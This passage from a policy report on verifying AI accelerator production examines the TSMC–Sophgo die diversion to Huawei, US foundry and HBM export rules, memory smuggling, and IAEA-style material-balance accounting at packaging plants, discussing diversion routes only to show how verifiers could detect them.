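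The diversion came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them, examined the processor on a finished Huawei product, the Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card. BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* recounts that the processor, an Ascend 910B, contained a die that TSMC had made. Two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters, in a story that The Japan Times (2025) carried, that the die matched the one TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery.

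heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that TSMC denied delivering anything to Huawei after September 2020, and that Huawei denied ever bringing the Ascend 910B to market. Sophgo said it had no direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. TSMC's denial may be literally true, since its deliveries went to Sophgo, but Huawei's is hard to reconcile with the card that TechInsights took apart.

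CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated the quantity at more than 2 million dies, and SemiAnalysis at 2.9 million. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* cites a reported figure of nearly 3 million. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* reports enough silicon for around a million dual-die processors, which fits the lower estimate. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two of the dies, so the difference between 2 million and 2.9 million amounts to 450,000 accelerators, if Huawei had enough memory for them. Outsiders have to estimate, but TSMC knows how many wafers it sold to Sophgo, and under a die registry the regulator would have known too.

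Even 2 million dies is 250 times the 8,000 needed to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents with the hypothetical accelerator, though Huawei's dies are slower. Production on this scale continued into a second year before anyone outside noticed.

The legal outcome is still open. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so $500 million of wafers could bring the $1 billion fine that Reuters mentioned in April 2025. A fine that large would be rare. In 2023, Seagate paid $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei, a little over a quarter of their value. The Commerce Department usually begins with a proposed charging letter, which lists the violations and calculates the fine, and the company has 30 days to answer. The department had taken no official action against TSMC when Tom's Hardware published *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making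 chips for blacklisted Huawei*. In its August 2026 letter, the House committee still called the penalty "potential", and there seems to have been no public settlement by early December.

### Which record would have caught it

A registry of finished accelerators would not have recorded these dies. They left TSMC before they were built into accelerators, and Huawei would not have registered the accelerators it made from them because it had no reason to join.

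A die registry would have listed all of them, with Sophgo as the customer. TSMC's material balance would have come to zero, because every wafer that left its stock had a matching sale. Cankaya's commitment would have made those entries permanent, including the false customer name. Somebody had to look beyond the foundry's records, at the design, the customer or the finished product, to learn that the name was false.

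A foundry needs the layout file to make a die, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that contracts may prohibit foundries from analysing a customer's confidential files, and that a chip's performance is difficult to judge from the file anyway. Comparing a new layout with a banned company's designs should be easier than judging its performance. TSMC had made Ascend processors for Huawei before the ban, so it had earlier designs to compare with, although a thoroughly revised design might not have matched.

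A check on the customer could have worked without the layout. Sophgo would have needed buyers for a million or more large AI processors. With a die registry, it would also have had to report the dies in finished units within a few months of delivery, or explain why it hadn't. Sophgo could have lied again and claimed that the dies were in its own products, but an inspector would then have asked to see some of those products, picked at random. If most of the dies had gone to Huawei, as the estimates suggest, a handful of requests would probably have exposed the lie.

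The teardown suggests another method, buying accelerators on the open market and identifying the dies inside. With a die registry, an investigator who read the identifier from a single Huawei card could have looked up the lot, the delivery date, the customer and every other die of the same design. The Sophgo investigation had to start by matching designs. If the designer included an identifier and the board's maker left the test pins usable, reading it takes an adapter and a few minutes. A verifier could buy and check accelerators regularly for a small fraction of the cost of inspecting plants. This would detect a diversion only after somebody had built accelerators with the dies, so it works better as a backstop than as the main control.

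### The US foundry due-diligence rule

The United States responded to the case with a control on the dies themselves. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry due-diligence rule, took effect on January 16, 2025. It applies to foundries that make other companies' designs and to contractors that package and test chips. The day it announced the rule, BIS also added more Chinese and Singaporean companies, including Sophgo, to its list of restricted buyers.

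Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS concluded that this did not work. Some chips with fewer transistors were powerful enough to need a licence, and a customer could order a die just under the limit and have a packaging company combine it with others. Customers could also misstate what a chip would do.

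The 2025 rule therefore requires a foundry or packager that wants to export an advanced logic chip to presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre processor and needs a licence. The House committee's letter explains an advanced chip as one from the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer. The foundry always knows which process it used, so a customer can't lie about that. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome the presumption. One depends on who designed the chip. The other two depend on the number of transistors and on whether the foundry or an approved contractor packages the chip.

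The count is an estimate that needs no help from the designer. The packager multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process fits into a square millimetre, and adds up the dies in the package:

count = (area × density) for die 1 + (area × density) for die 2 + …

The January 2025 rule exempts a package only if its total transistor count is below 30 billion. Suppose a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. A die of 300 square millimetres then counts as 27 billion and qualifies, but a package with two of them counts as 54 billion and doesn't. A full-size accelerator die of 800 square millimetres exceeds the limit by itself, at 72 billion. The total can be known only at packaging, so the exemption depends on the packager's honesty. BIS initially approved 24 packagers, including TSMC, Samsung, ASE and Amkor.

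On the design side, BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet. A second group, the "authorized" designers, are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of a list of mostly allied countries, and have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. They must give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry's report includes the designer's products, the quantity of each that it sold, and a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination or a buyer seems to be paying too much. Authorized status was meant to be temporary. After December 31, 2026, a designer keeps it only for 180 days after applying for full approval. This cutoff was originally April 13, but BIS (2026) postponed it in April 2026.

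These reports are the nearest thing in current law to a die registry, but they leave out the largest flows. Foundries don't have to report on approved designers, so Nvidia's dies don't appear in them. The reports give quantities without die identifiers, and nobody compares them with the number of accelerators that leave the packaging plants. These gaps are understandable in a rule meant to catch suspicious customers. A verifier who wanted full accounts could extend the same reporting channel to every designer and add the identifiers.

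The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's orders. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could be neither an approved nor an authorized designer, and a package containing a die of that class would have been far over the transistor limit, so TSMC would have needed a licence to ship the dies. A front company in a third country with hidden Chinese owners would have been harder to catch, because the decision would depend on the vetting form or a packager's statement.

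For more than a year, it was unclear how much of the rule still applied. The rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, another measure from the Biden administration's last days, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. In its August 2026 letter, the House committee warned that foundries might conclude they could again export unpackaged dies without the checks, although as far as it knew, TSMC and others were still complying. The committee asked BIS to remove the doubt.

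A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide requirement but keeps the presumption about advanced dies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule narrows the ways that designers who are neither approved nor authorized can overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. BIS says it wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use chip plants in third countries. Lee (2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, writes that the rule sharply cuts back the route through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad.

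The stricter presumption also affects many chips that have nothing to do with AI. Within days, TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers until they could prove their chips complied with the rules, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about ten years old, and the paused shipments include processors for phones, televisions and cars.

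## Recording high-bandwidth memory stacks

Huawei needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make accelerators from the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) described HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production, and according to Epoch AI it was still the main constraint in 2026. Proposals to control a single component usually choose HBM, partly because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it.

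Accelerators also stall without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To generate each word, a processor has to read much of its memory, and it can't compute faster than the data arrives. Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950PR both hold 128 gigabytes, but the 910C has HBM and the 950PR probably doesn't. By Epoch AI's figures, the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second and the 910C twice as much. Reading the whole memory once takes the 950PR 0.08 seconds and the 910C 0.04, so the 950PR can read a model that fills its memory only about 12 times a second.

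AI Frontiers and Wang both report that HBM accounts for about half the cost of making an AI chip. A verifier can record the handover of HBM stacks from the memory maker to the packaging plant.

### The serial number inside a stack

JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, requires each stack to carry a small block of read-only data that identifies it. In JESD235A, the standard for an early generation of HBM, this block includes a 34-bit serial number, defined as a "Unique ID per device", and codes for the maker and the place, year and week of manufacture. Thirty-four bits allow about 17 billion different numbers, far more than the industry has needed so far. The processor beside the stack can read the block at any time without disturbing the data in memory.

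It does so through a test port that follows another standard, IEEE 1500. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, says this port is integral to HBM from the first generation to HBM3. Newer stacks therefore probably have a similar identifier. A registry's designer should confirm this in the HBM3 and HBM4 standards and ask the three makers whether they give every stack its own number.

A loose stack is harder to read because its contacts are 25 micrometres wide, about a third of the width of a human hair, and reaching them takes laboratory equipment. Inside a package, the port connects to the logic die, so the accelerator's software has to report the number. JESD235A requires the packager to route a set of test contacts to the outside of the package, but it lets the memory maker decide what they do. An inspector would therefore need help from either the accelerator's designer or the memory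 maker, and the registry's rules should require one of them to provide it.

### Counting stacks or listing them

The simpler record is a count. Each memory maker reports how many stacks of each type it shipped to each packager, and the packager reports how many arrived. Both already have these figures for their invoices, and a difference between the two counts shows that stacks went missing on the way. But a count would not change if someone replaced a thousand good stacks with a thousand rejects. It also doesn't show where a stack came from if it turns up somewhere unexpected.

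A memory stack's serial number can identify its buyer if the maker keeps a record of which numbers it sold to whom. The date code, which gives the week of manufacture, is useful even without that record. People who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C found Samsung and SK Hynix memory inside, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. This is weak evidence of smuggling, because Huawei bought a great deal of foreign memory before the United States restricted it at the end of 2024. A later date code would be much stronger evidence, because a stack made in June 2025, for example, can't have come from a stockpile bought in 2024.

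A registry could routinely collect counts of memory stacks and leave the lists of serial numbers with the makers until someone needs to trace a stray stack. The makers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each list so that any later change would be detectable, as Cankaya proposes for TSMC's die records.

### The December 2024 rule

The US controls HBM exports through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS issued the rule on December 2, 2024, and exporters had to comply with its HBM provisions from December 31. They need a licence to send HBM to China, to any other country on a list of mostly arms-embargoed states, or to a company headquartered in any of these countries. BIS reviews licence applications for Chinese companies with a presumption of denial.

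The rule defines the memory it controls by bandwidth density, which is the data rate of a stack divided by its area:

bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ square millimetres

The U.S. export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applies to stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack in Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra moves about 1,000 gigabytes per second and has an area of a little over 100 square millimetres, so its density is roughly 8 or 9. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the control covered every HBM stack in production at the time, including those made outside the United States.

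All of this applies only to HBM sold alone. Once a packager has built a stack into a larger product, the rules for that product apply, and the rules for an AI chip depend mainly on its processing performance. This usually makes sense, since otherwise every accelerator would need separate licences for its processor and memory. But it means that a package with excellent memory and a very weak processor may need no licence.

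BIS foresaw part of the problem. According to TechRadar, memory stays subject to export controls if the die attached to it is only an interface, and the exclusion applies only where the package's "dominant function" is processing. TechRadar points out that this is hard to claim for a package whose value is almost all in its memory. If that reading is right, BIS could act against such exports without a new rule. However, the exporter classifies the package first, and a customs officer cannot measure a dominant function.

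### A stack count in US law

The same rule includes component-level accounting on a small scale. An exception lets American and allied companies send some HBM to packaging plants in China without a licence. The designer of the finished package must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the plant. Distributors can't use the exception. A packager from the United States or an allied country confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other packager must return the finished packages to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside them and compares the total with the number sent.

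If the two numbers differ by more than 1 percent, the exporter has to stop supplying that plant and that designer until it finds the reason. If it can't find one, it has to report the quantities, dates and companies to BIS within 60 days of noticing the difference. *New BIS License Type C71* (2024) announced a separate customs code for exports under the exception, which lets officials identify them in trade data.

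These are the right records for a verifier, but they cover few shipments. The exception applies only to stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3, which excludes all recent generations. It is also relevant only when a shipment would otherwise need a licence. A stack shipped from South Korea to a plant in Taiwan for a non-Chinese customer doesn't need one, so nobody has to make the count. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about ten discrepancy reports a year.

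### Packages below a registry's threshold

A unit-level registry that lists only accelerators above a performance threshold has the same gap as the export rule. In the running example, 4,000 of the hypothetical accelerators provide 10,000 H100-equivalents and need 32,000 stacks. The same number of stacks could go into 16,000 packages, each with a weak processor and two stacks. None of these packages would reach the threshold, so even a registry that was complete by its own rules would list none of them.

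Getting a stack out of a package can destroy it, which raises the number that a builder needs. If a share r of the stacks survives, the memory term in the earlier formula changes from S/s to

r × S/s

If half the stacks survive, 4,000 accelerators take 64,000 stacks. A verifier who doesn't know the survival rate r should assume that all of them survive, because a lower guess could underestimate the loss.

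The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is better protected than most proposals because it limits a cluster's total memory as well as its computing power. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, which 54 stacks of 24 gigabytes would exceed. But the limit applies to AI chips, and a party could argue that a package with a weak processor isn't an AI chip. The treaty's definition of an AI chip should mention memory explicitly.

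### Huawei's stockpile

Most of the foreign memory in Huawei's accelerators probably reached China before the rule took effect. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimated the stockpile at 13 million stacks and named Samsung as the main supplier. The 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs mentioned earlier are based on this estimate. According to TechRadar's account of it, 11.4 million of the stacks came directly from Samsung, and Chinese buyers acquired about 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement.

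The estimate is uncertain, and so is Huawei's share. AI Frontiers attributes part of the buying to Baidu. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, and from there it works out what was left at the start of 2026. Its calculation, converted here from gigabytes to stacks, is a simple material balance:

- Opening stock: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks.
- Use: 300,000 of the older Ascend 910B with four stacks each and 610,000 of the 910C with eight, which makes 6.1 million. If one package in five fails, Huawei needed 7.6 million.
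- Remainder: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs with the same failure rate.

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it depends heavily on the assumptions. If 30 percent of packages fail, the remaining stacks are enough for only 150,000 accelerators. If Huawei started with all 13 million stacks, the remainder is enough for 540,000. A registry that starts with an estimated stock of memory would have the same uncertainty for years, so its first task should be to get each party to declare its stacks and let inspectors count them.

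Comparing sales with use might have revealed the stockpile while it was growing. Wang reported in December 2024 that China provided 20 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue that year, but that Chinese accelerators accounted for only about 1 percent of the HBM used worldwide. Even if Samsung had only a quarter of the market, China would have been buying about five times as much HBM as its accelerators used. These figures are analysts' estimates, and stockpiling may not explain the whole gap, but a gap that large would have justified asking Samsung's customers what they were doing with the memory.

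### The diversions reported in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, SemiAnalysis alleged that memory was still reaching China after the rule took effect. According to TechRadar's summary, CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's HBM in Greater China, was supplying an older generation, HBM2E, to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese design-services company. The memory then allegedly went to China in packages with inexpensive processors. Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the *Taipei Times* that nobody could recover a stack from such a package.

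The public evidence on quantities comes from the revenue figures that both companies publish every month. Analysts interpreted sharp increases as sales of restricted memory. When the figures returned to normal, SemiAnalysis concluded that the route had closed, and AI Frontiers repeated that judgement in February 2026. To estimate volumes, Epoch AI takes the revenue above the usual level and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. At that price a 16-gigabyte stack costs $240, so each $100 million of extra revenue would represent about 400,000 stacks. Epoch AI rightly calls its result highly speculative. Revenue can rise for ordinary reasons, and a fall may only mean that the trade has moved to another company.

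In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that smugglers were exporting HBM attached to low-end processors and detaching it in China. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) reported that a broker in Shenzhen said one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei had reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

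Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements can be true even if The Information's report is accurate, since the smugglers may buy from the companies' customers. TechRadar notes that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and contains no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Faraday's claim that recovery is impossible now looks doubtful, but it is still unknown how many stacks survive recovery.

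The price is the most informative figure in the report, and it suggests scarcity. If smugglers were bringing in as much memory as Chinese companies wanted, the price probably would not have risen so steeply, though memory has become more expensive everywhere. At $4,000 each, the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT, Huawei's late-2026 model, would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes that the whole accelerator sells for about $20,000. Few buyers could afford that in large numbers, though a government with a secret project might be willing to pay it.

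If customers find their own memory, as they were asked to, a verifier who watches purchases by accelerator designers would not see stacks that a cloud company buys and delivers to Huawei's packager. The memory maker's list of sales, followed through any distributor to the final package, would have revealed either route. That list would be short under the US licence exception, which bans distributors.

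### Closing the gap

One remedy is to classify a package by its memory as well as its processor. The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 is a partial precedent. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the rule's limit of 30 billion transistors rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but only for packages without HBM. Packagers who want the higher limit therefore already have to establish whether a package contains HBM.

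BIS could also compare a package's memory bandwidth with its processing performance. Each second, Nvidia's B300 moves 8 terabytes and performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations, or about 0.6 bytes for every thousand operations. Huawei's 950DT has a ratio of 2. A package with the B300's memory and 1 percent of its processing performance would have a ratio of about 59. A limit between 2 and 59 would identify packages with far more memory bandwidth than is usual for their processing performance. An exporter who chose a stronger processor to get below that limit would come closer to the existing limit on performance. But some network processors and programmable chips also need a lot of memory bandwidth for little arithmetic, so a high ratio is better used as a reason for officials to examine a shipment than as grounds for a ban.

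A registry can avoid the threshold by registering every package that contains HBM. The extra work would be modest, because most HBM goes to a few large designers, and a registry would list nearly all of their accelerators anyway. Random inspection would then work very well against this kind of diversion, because someone who has taken the packages apart can't show them to an inspector. If 90 percent of a batch no longer exists, the chance that two randomly chosen packages are both intact is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. This assumes that inspectors can get into the place where the owner claims to keep the packages, which US officials have had difficulty doing in China.

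The remaining possibility is to reconcile the stacks that makers sell with those in registered accelerators, a balance the next section sets out in full. Memory in low-end packages would then show up as missing even if the registry kept its performance threshold. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, which would contain about 47 million stacks at eight each. The 1 percent tolerance that US law allows before anyone has to investigate would be 470,000 stacks, almost fifteen times the 32,000 that matter in the running example.

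Registering every package with HBM seems the best of these options, partly because it makes reconciliation easier. Each stack must then be in a registered package, in somebody's stock or in the scrap records, because no large class of legitimate products is left unregistered. AI Frontiers suggests that BIS also warn packagers about orders in which the memory would be easy to remove, and that Congress reward whistleblowers. Whistleblower rewards suit this trade well, since almost everything the public knows about it comes from insiders.

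### When China makes more of its own HBM

All three remedies are easier while three companies outside China make nearly all of the memory. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding, and a smaller company, XMC, has also started making HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with memory from several sources:

| Accelerator | Source of the memory | Units in 2026 |
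|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Memory other than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, spared in part by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The last row is the speculative one. If its estimate is right, the loss is 320,000 stacks, or 40,000 H100-equivalents at about half an H100 per accelerator. Even if the estimate is four times too high, the loss would reach the 10,000 H100-equivalent mark in a single year.

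Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. But Zakaria (2025) reported in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that some experts expected no more than 40 percent of CXMT's HBM3 stacks to work before the second half of 2026. He expects CXMT to struggle with HBM4E, three generations later, because it lacks the most advanced lithography machines and a source of advanced logic dies for the base of each stack. Chinese companies will therefore probably still want foreign memory in 2028, though they will depend on it less.

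Export classification loses most of its value as China makes more of its own high-bandwidth memory. BIS's classifications don't affect a stack that CXMT makes and a Chinese plant packages for use in China. Tighter classification is still worthwhile while foreign memory is better, but it can't cap the number of accelerators China builds.

Reconciliation fails in a different way, because a balance that covered only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would miss Chinese production. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese makers will supply about 1 percent of the world's usable HBM in 2026 and about 6 percent in 2028. That 6 percent would be enough for around a million H100-equivalents a year, a hundred times the 10,000 mark. Anyone with unexplained foreign stacks could also claim they were Chinese-made, unless an inspector could read the maker's code. To close the gap, CXMT and XMC would have to report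 their production and let inspectors check it, which is realistic only under an agreement that China has joined.

Registering every package with HBM would still work under such an agreement, because it doesn't matter who made the memory. Deciding what counts as HBM would be difficult. Huawei uses its own names for the memory in its 950 series, and Epoch AI thinks CXMT may have custom-designed some of it without following a JEDEC standard. If so, standard equipment might not find a serial number. Even JESD235A assigns maker codes only to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A registry should define the memory by bandwidth density, as the US rule does, and require a readable identifier from every maker.

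The 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's expected production in 2026, would probably remain outside any such definition. As with other accelerators that don't use HBM, a verifier would have to rely on records of logic dies, in this case SMIC's.

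## Balancing the books at the packaging plant

Logic dies, HBM stacks and interposers enter the packaging plant as separate parts and leave it as packaged accelerators or as rejects. It is the only plant on the production line that handles both the parts that component-level accounting covers and the units that a registry lists. An inspector who knows how many parts went in, how many accelerators came out and what happened to the rest can check the part records and the registry against each other.

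Nuclear inspectors have used this method for decades. The IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, divides plants into areas and draws up a material balance for each area over a fixed period. For parts, the equation is

unaccounted-for quantity = (opening stock + receipts − shipments − recorded losses) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book stock, which is what should be on the premises. The closing stock has to come from a physical count. If the plant calculates it by subtraction instead, the balance will always be zero, even when parts are missing.

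### What an inspector would ask for

The inspector needs five figures for each kind of part, with the documents behind them:

- Opening stock: everything on the premises at the start, whoever owns it, including parts in half-assembled packages and stockpiles from before the registry began.
- Receipts: deliveries during the period, as both the sender and the plant counted them.
- Process losses: dies that failed wafer test, packages that failed final test, and parts that broke in handling.
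- Output: accelerators that passed final test, with the identifiers that go into the registry.
- Closing stock: a count of what is left, on a date when inspectors can be there.

Opening stock is large. Epoch AI assumes that dies spend one to four weeks in testing and cutting and about eight more in packaging, assembly and final test, so a busy plant has roughly two months of production on the line. Designers also hold stock. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 list $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of half-finished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI assumes that the raw materials for AI chips are mainly HBM. At about $15 a gigabyte, that would mean several million stacks. A 1 percent error in counting five million stacks is 50,000, more than the 32,000 that matter in the running example.

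Later balances will not reveal a mistake in the first count. If a plant leaves 50,000 stacks out of its opening stock and every later closing stock, each balance still comes to zero. Inspectors should therefore put more effort into the first count than into any later one, and search warehouses as well as production lines.

### One month's balance

Suppose one plant does both the wafer test and the packaging for the hypothetical accelerator, which has two dies, eight stacks and one interposer. Each month it receives 10,000 wafers with 60 candidate dies each. At a 70 percent yield, 420,000 of the 600,000 dies pass and 180,000 fail. The plant also finishes 200,000 packages a month, and 95 percent pass final test.

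| | Logic dies | HBM stacks | Interposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 800,000 | 3,200,000 | 400,000 |
| Plus receipts | 600,000 | 1,680,000 | 210,000 |
| Minus failures at wafer test | 180,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus parts in accelerators that passed | 380,000 | 1,520,000 | 190,000 |
| Minus parts in packages that failed | 20,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Book stock | 820,000 | 3,280,000 | 410,000 |
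| Closing stock, by count | 820,000 | 3,280,000 | 410,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the true yield was 71 percent. The wafers held 426,000 good dies, but the plant recorded 420,000, and somebody took the other 6,000. Every figure in the table stays the same, because the missing dies are counted among the 180,000 recorded failures. The IAEA warns about such entries because an operator can adjust an unverified loss to get the desired balance.

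If the yield is uncertain by one percentage point, enough dies for 3,000 accelerators can therefore go missing each month without being noticed. At that rate, the losses would reach 8,000 dies, which correspond to 10,000 H100-equivalents, in less than six weeks.

### Memory as a check on the dies

Those 3,000 accelerators would also need 24,000 HBM stacks. The packaging plant can't hide stacks among failures at wafer test, because the memory makers test their stacks before selling them. If the stacks came from the plant's stock, the month-end count would be 3,256,000 instead of 3,280,000. If they disappeared at the memory maker before shipment, someone there would have to record them as failures too. Two companies would then have false books, and the amounts would have to match for the diverted parts to be usable.

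The parts list provides another test. If the plant finishes P packages, it should have used

2P dies, 8P stacks and P interposers

For 200,000 packages, that means 400,000 dies, 1.6 million stacks and 200,000 interposers. A plant that reported 1,624,000 stacks for the same number of packages would have to explain the extra 24,000.

This comparison can't detect a working accelerator that the plant records as a failed package. Such a unit contains dies, memory and an interposer in the right proportions, so all three columns still balance. For each percentage point of uncertainty about the packaging yield, the plant could hide 2,000 complete accelerators a month without the memory maker's help. That makes uncertainty about packaging yield more dangerous than the same uncertainty about die yield, so inspectors need to see the failed packages themselves, under the custody rules described in a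 later section.

BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, a US export rule, requires a stack count that has no entry for losses. An honest plant with a 95 percent packaging yield would exceed the rule's 1 percent tolerance every time, unless it also returned its rejects. This may be inconvenient, but it gives the exporter a reason to ask for them.

### When the two balances fail together

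The cross-check fails if the foundry, the packager and the memory maker falsify their books together. A conspiracy between TSMC and SK Hynix would involve employees in two countries, and either government could uncover it. A conspiracy between two companies in the same country would be easier, especially if the government ordered it.

A company that makes all the parts can falsify its records without conspiring with anyone. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei wants to own the production of logic dies, memory and packaging, and they believe it already owns and operates some nominally separate plants. Samsung, too, has a foundry, a memory business and packaging lines. When one company keeps all the books, their agreement is evidence of little more than consistent bookkeeping. Inspectors would then need to gather their own evidence, for example with the cameras and continuous monitoring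 at plant gates that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests for highly concentrated suppliers. If monitoring production proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider a ban on making any new AI chips. A ban would be easier to verify, but the world would lose the chips' harmless uses.

An old stockpile defeats the check even if every company is honest. A builder who already has the memory needs only dies, so no stacks go missing from anyone's current accounts. Huawei's estimated stockpile of 13 million stacks shows how much memory could exist before a registry begins. The 24,000 stacks in the example would be less than 0.2 percent of it. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months. A country that had kept even a small part of both stocks could build accelerators without taking anything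 from a monitored plant.

Stockpiles become less useful as designs change. Epoch AI describes Huawei's stockpiled Samsung memory as mostly HBM2E, an older generation that doesn't fit the Ascend 950DT, and models the stockpile as fully used by the end of 2026. The declaration of opening stock should therefore list memory stacks by generation, so inspectors can work out which dies the stacks fit. Accelerators without HBM have no memory balance to check the dies against.

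### Average yields or individual dies

Plants can account for dies by counting wafers and applying an average yield, or by recording each die. The IAEA makes a similar distinction. If a plant handles countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the unaccounted-for quantity should be zero, and anything else needs investigation. Inspectors expect a difference at plants that handle powders or liquids, because every measurement has an error. Under the agency's standards, the expected error, expressed as a standard deviation, is 0.2 percent of the material for uranium enrichment, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 percent for separate waste storage.

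Dies can be counted, but an account based on average yield estimates their number, as if they were a powder. An error of 6,000 in 600,000 candidate dies is 1 percent, about the same as in plutonium reprocessing. Nuclear inspectors have struggled with errors of that size. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT concluded that the IAEA couldn't meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

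It seems natural to wait for the small differences to add up. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes this as looking for a shift in the average of many balances, and notes that a shift is hard to see when it is small compared with the ordinary variation. Suppose that the number of good dies varies at random from month to month with a standard deviation of σ, and that someone takes d dies every month. After m months the loss is m × d, while the random variation in the total has grown only to σ√m. The loss exceeds three standard deviations, a common threshold for raising an alarm, when

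m > (3σ/d)²

If σ is 3,000 dies, or half a percentage point of yield, and the thief takes 500 dies a month, m is 324 months, or 27 years. The thief would have 8,000 dies after 16 months. In practice the inspector would do even worse, because engineers keep improving the process, which shifts the average.

With a record of each die, the inspector no longer has to know what the yield should have been. The wafer map lists every die that failed, so the inspector can ask whether a particular die marked bad really was bad. The machines that pick good dies off a sawn wafer normally leave the failures on the adhesive film beneath it. If the plant keeps these films, the inspector can compare them with the map. Any empty position where the map shows a failed die needs an explanation.

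A thief might leave good dies on the film and collect them later as scrap, so inspectors should also retest some of the failures. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. With 180,000 recorded failures, 6,000 of them false, and a 10 percent chance of missing them, n is 70. For the patient thief who takes 500 dies a month, a single month's check would need 828 retests. But if the failures stay available, about 52 retests a month would add up to the same 90 percent chance of finding at least one false failure by the time the total reached 8,000. Inspectors could do in 16 months what would take 27 years with averages.

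To retest dies, inspectors would rely on a tester that belongs to the plant or its contractor and a test program that belongs to the designer. They could check the results by mixing in dies whose condition they already know. Because some failed dies would still work in a weaker accelerator, the record should give the reason for each failure. Foundries treat yields as trade secrets, so inspectors may have to read the maps at the plant without taking copies.

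### Published yields and capacity for 2025 and 2026

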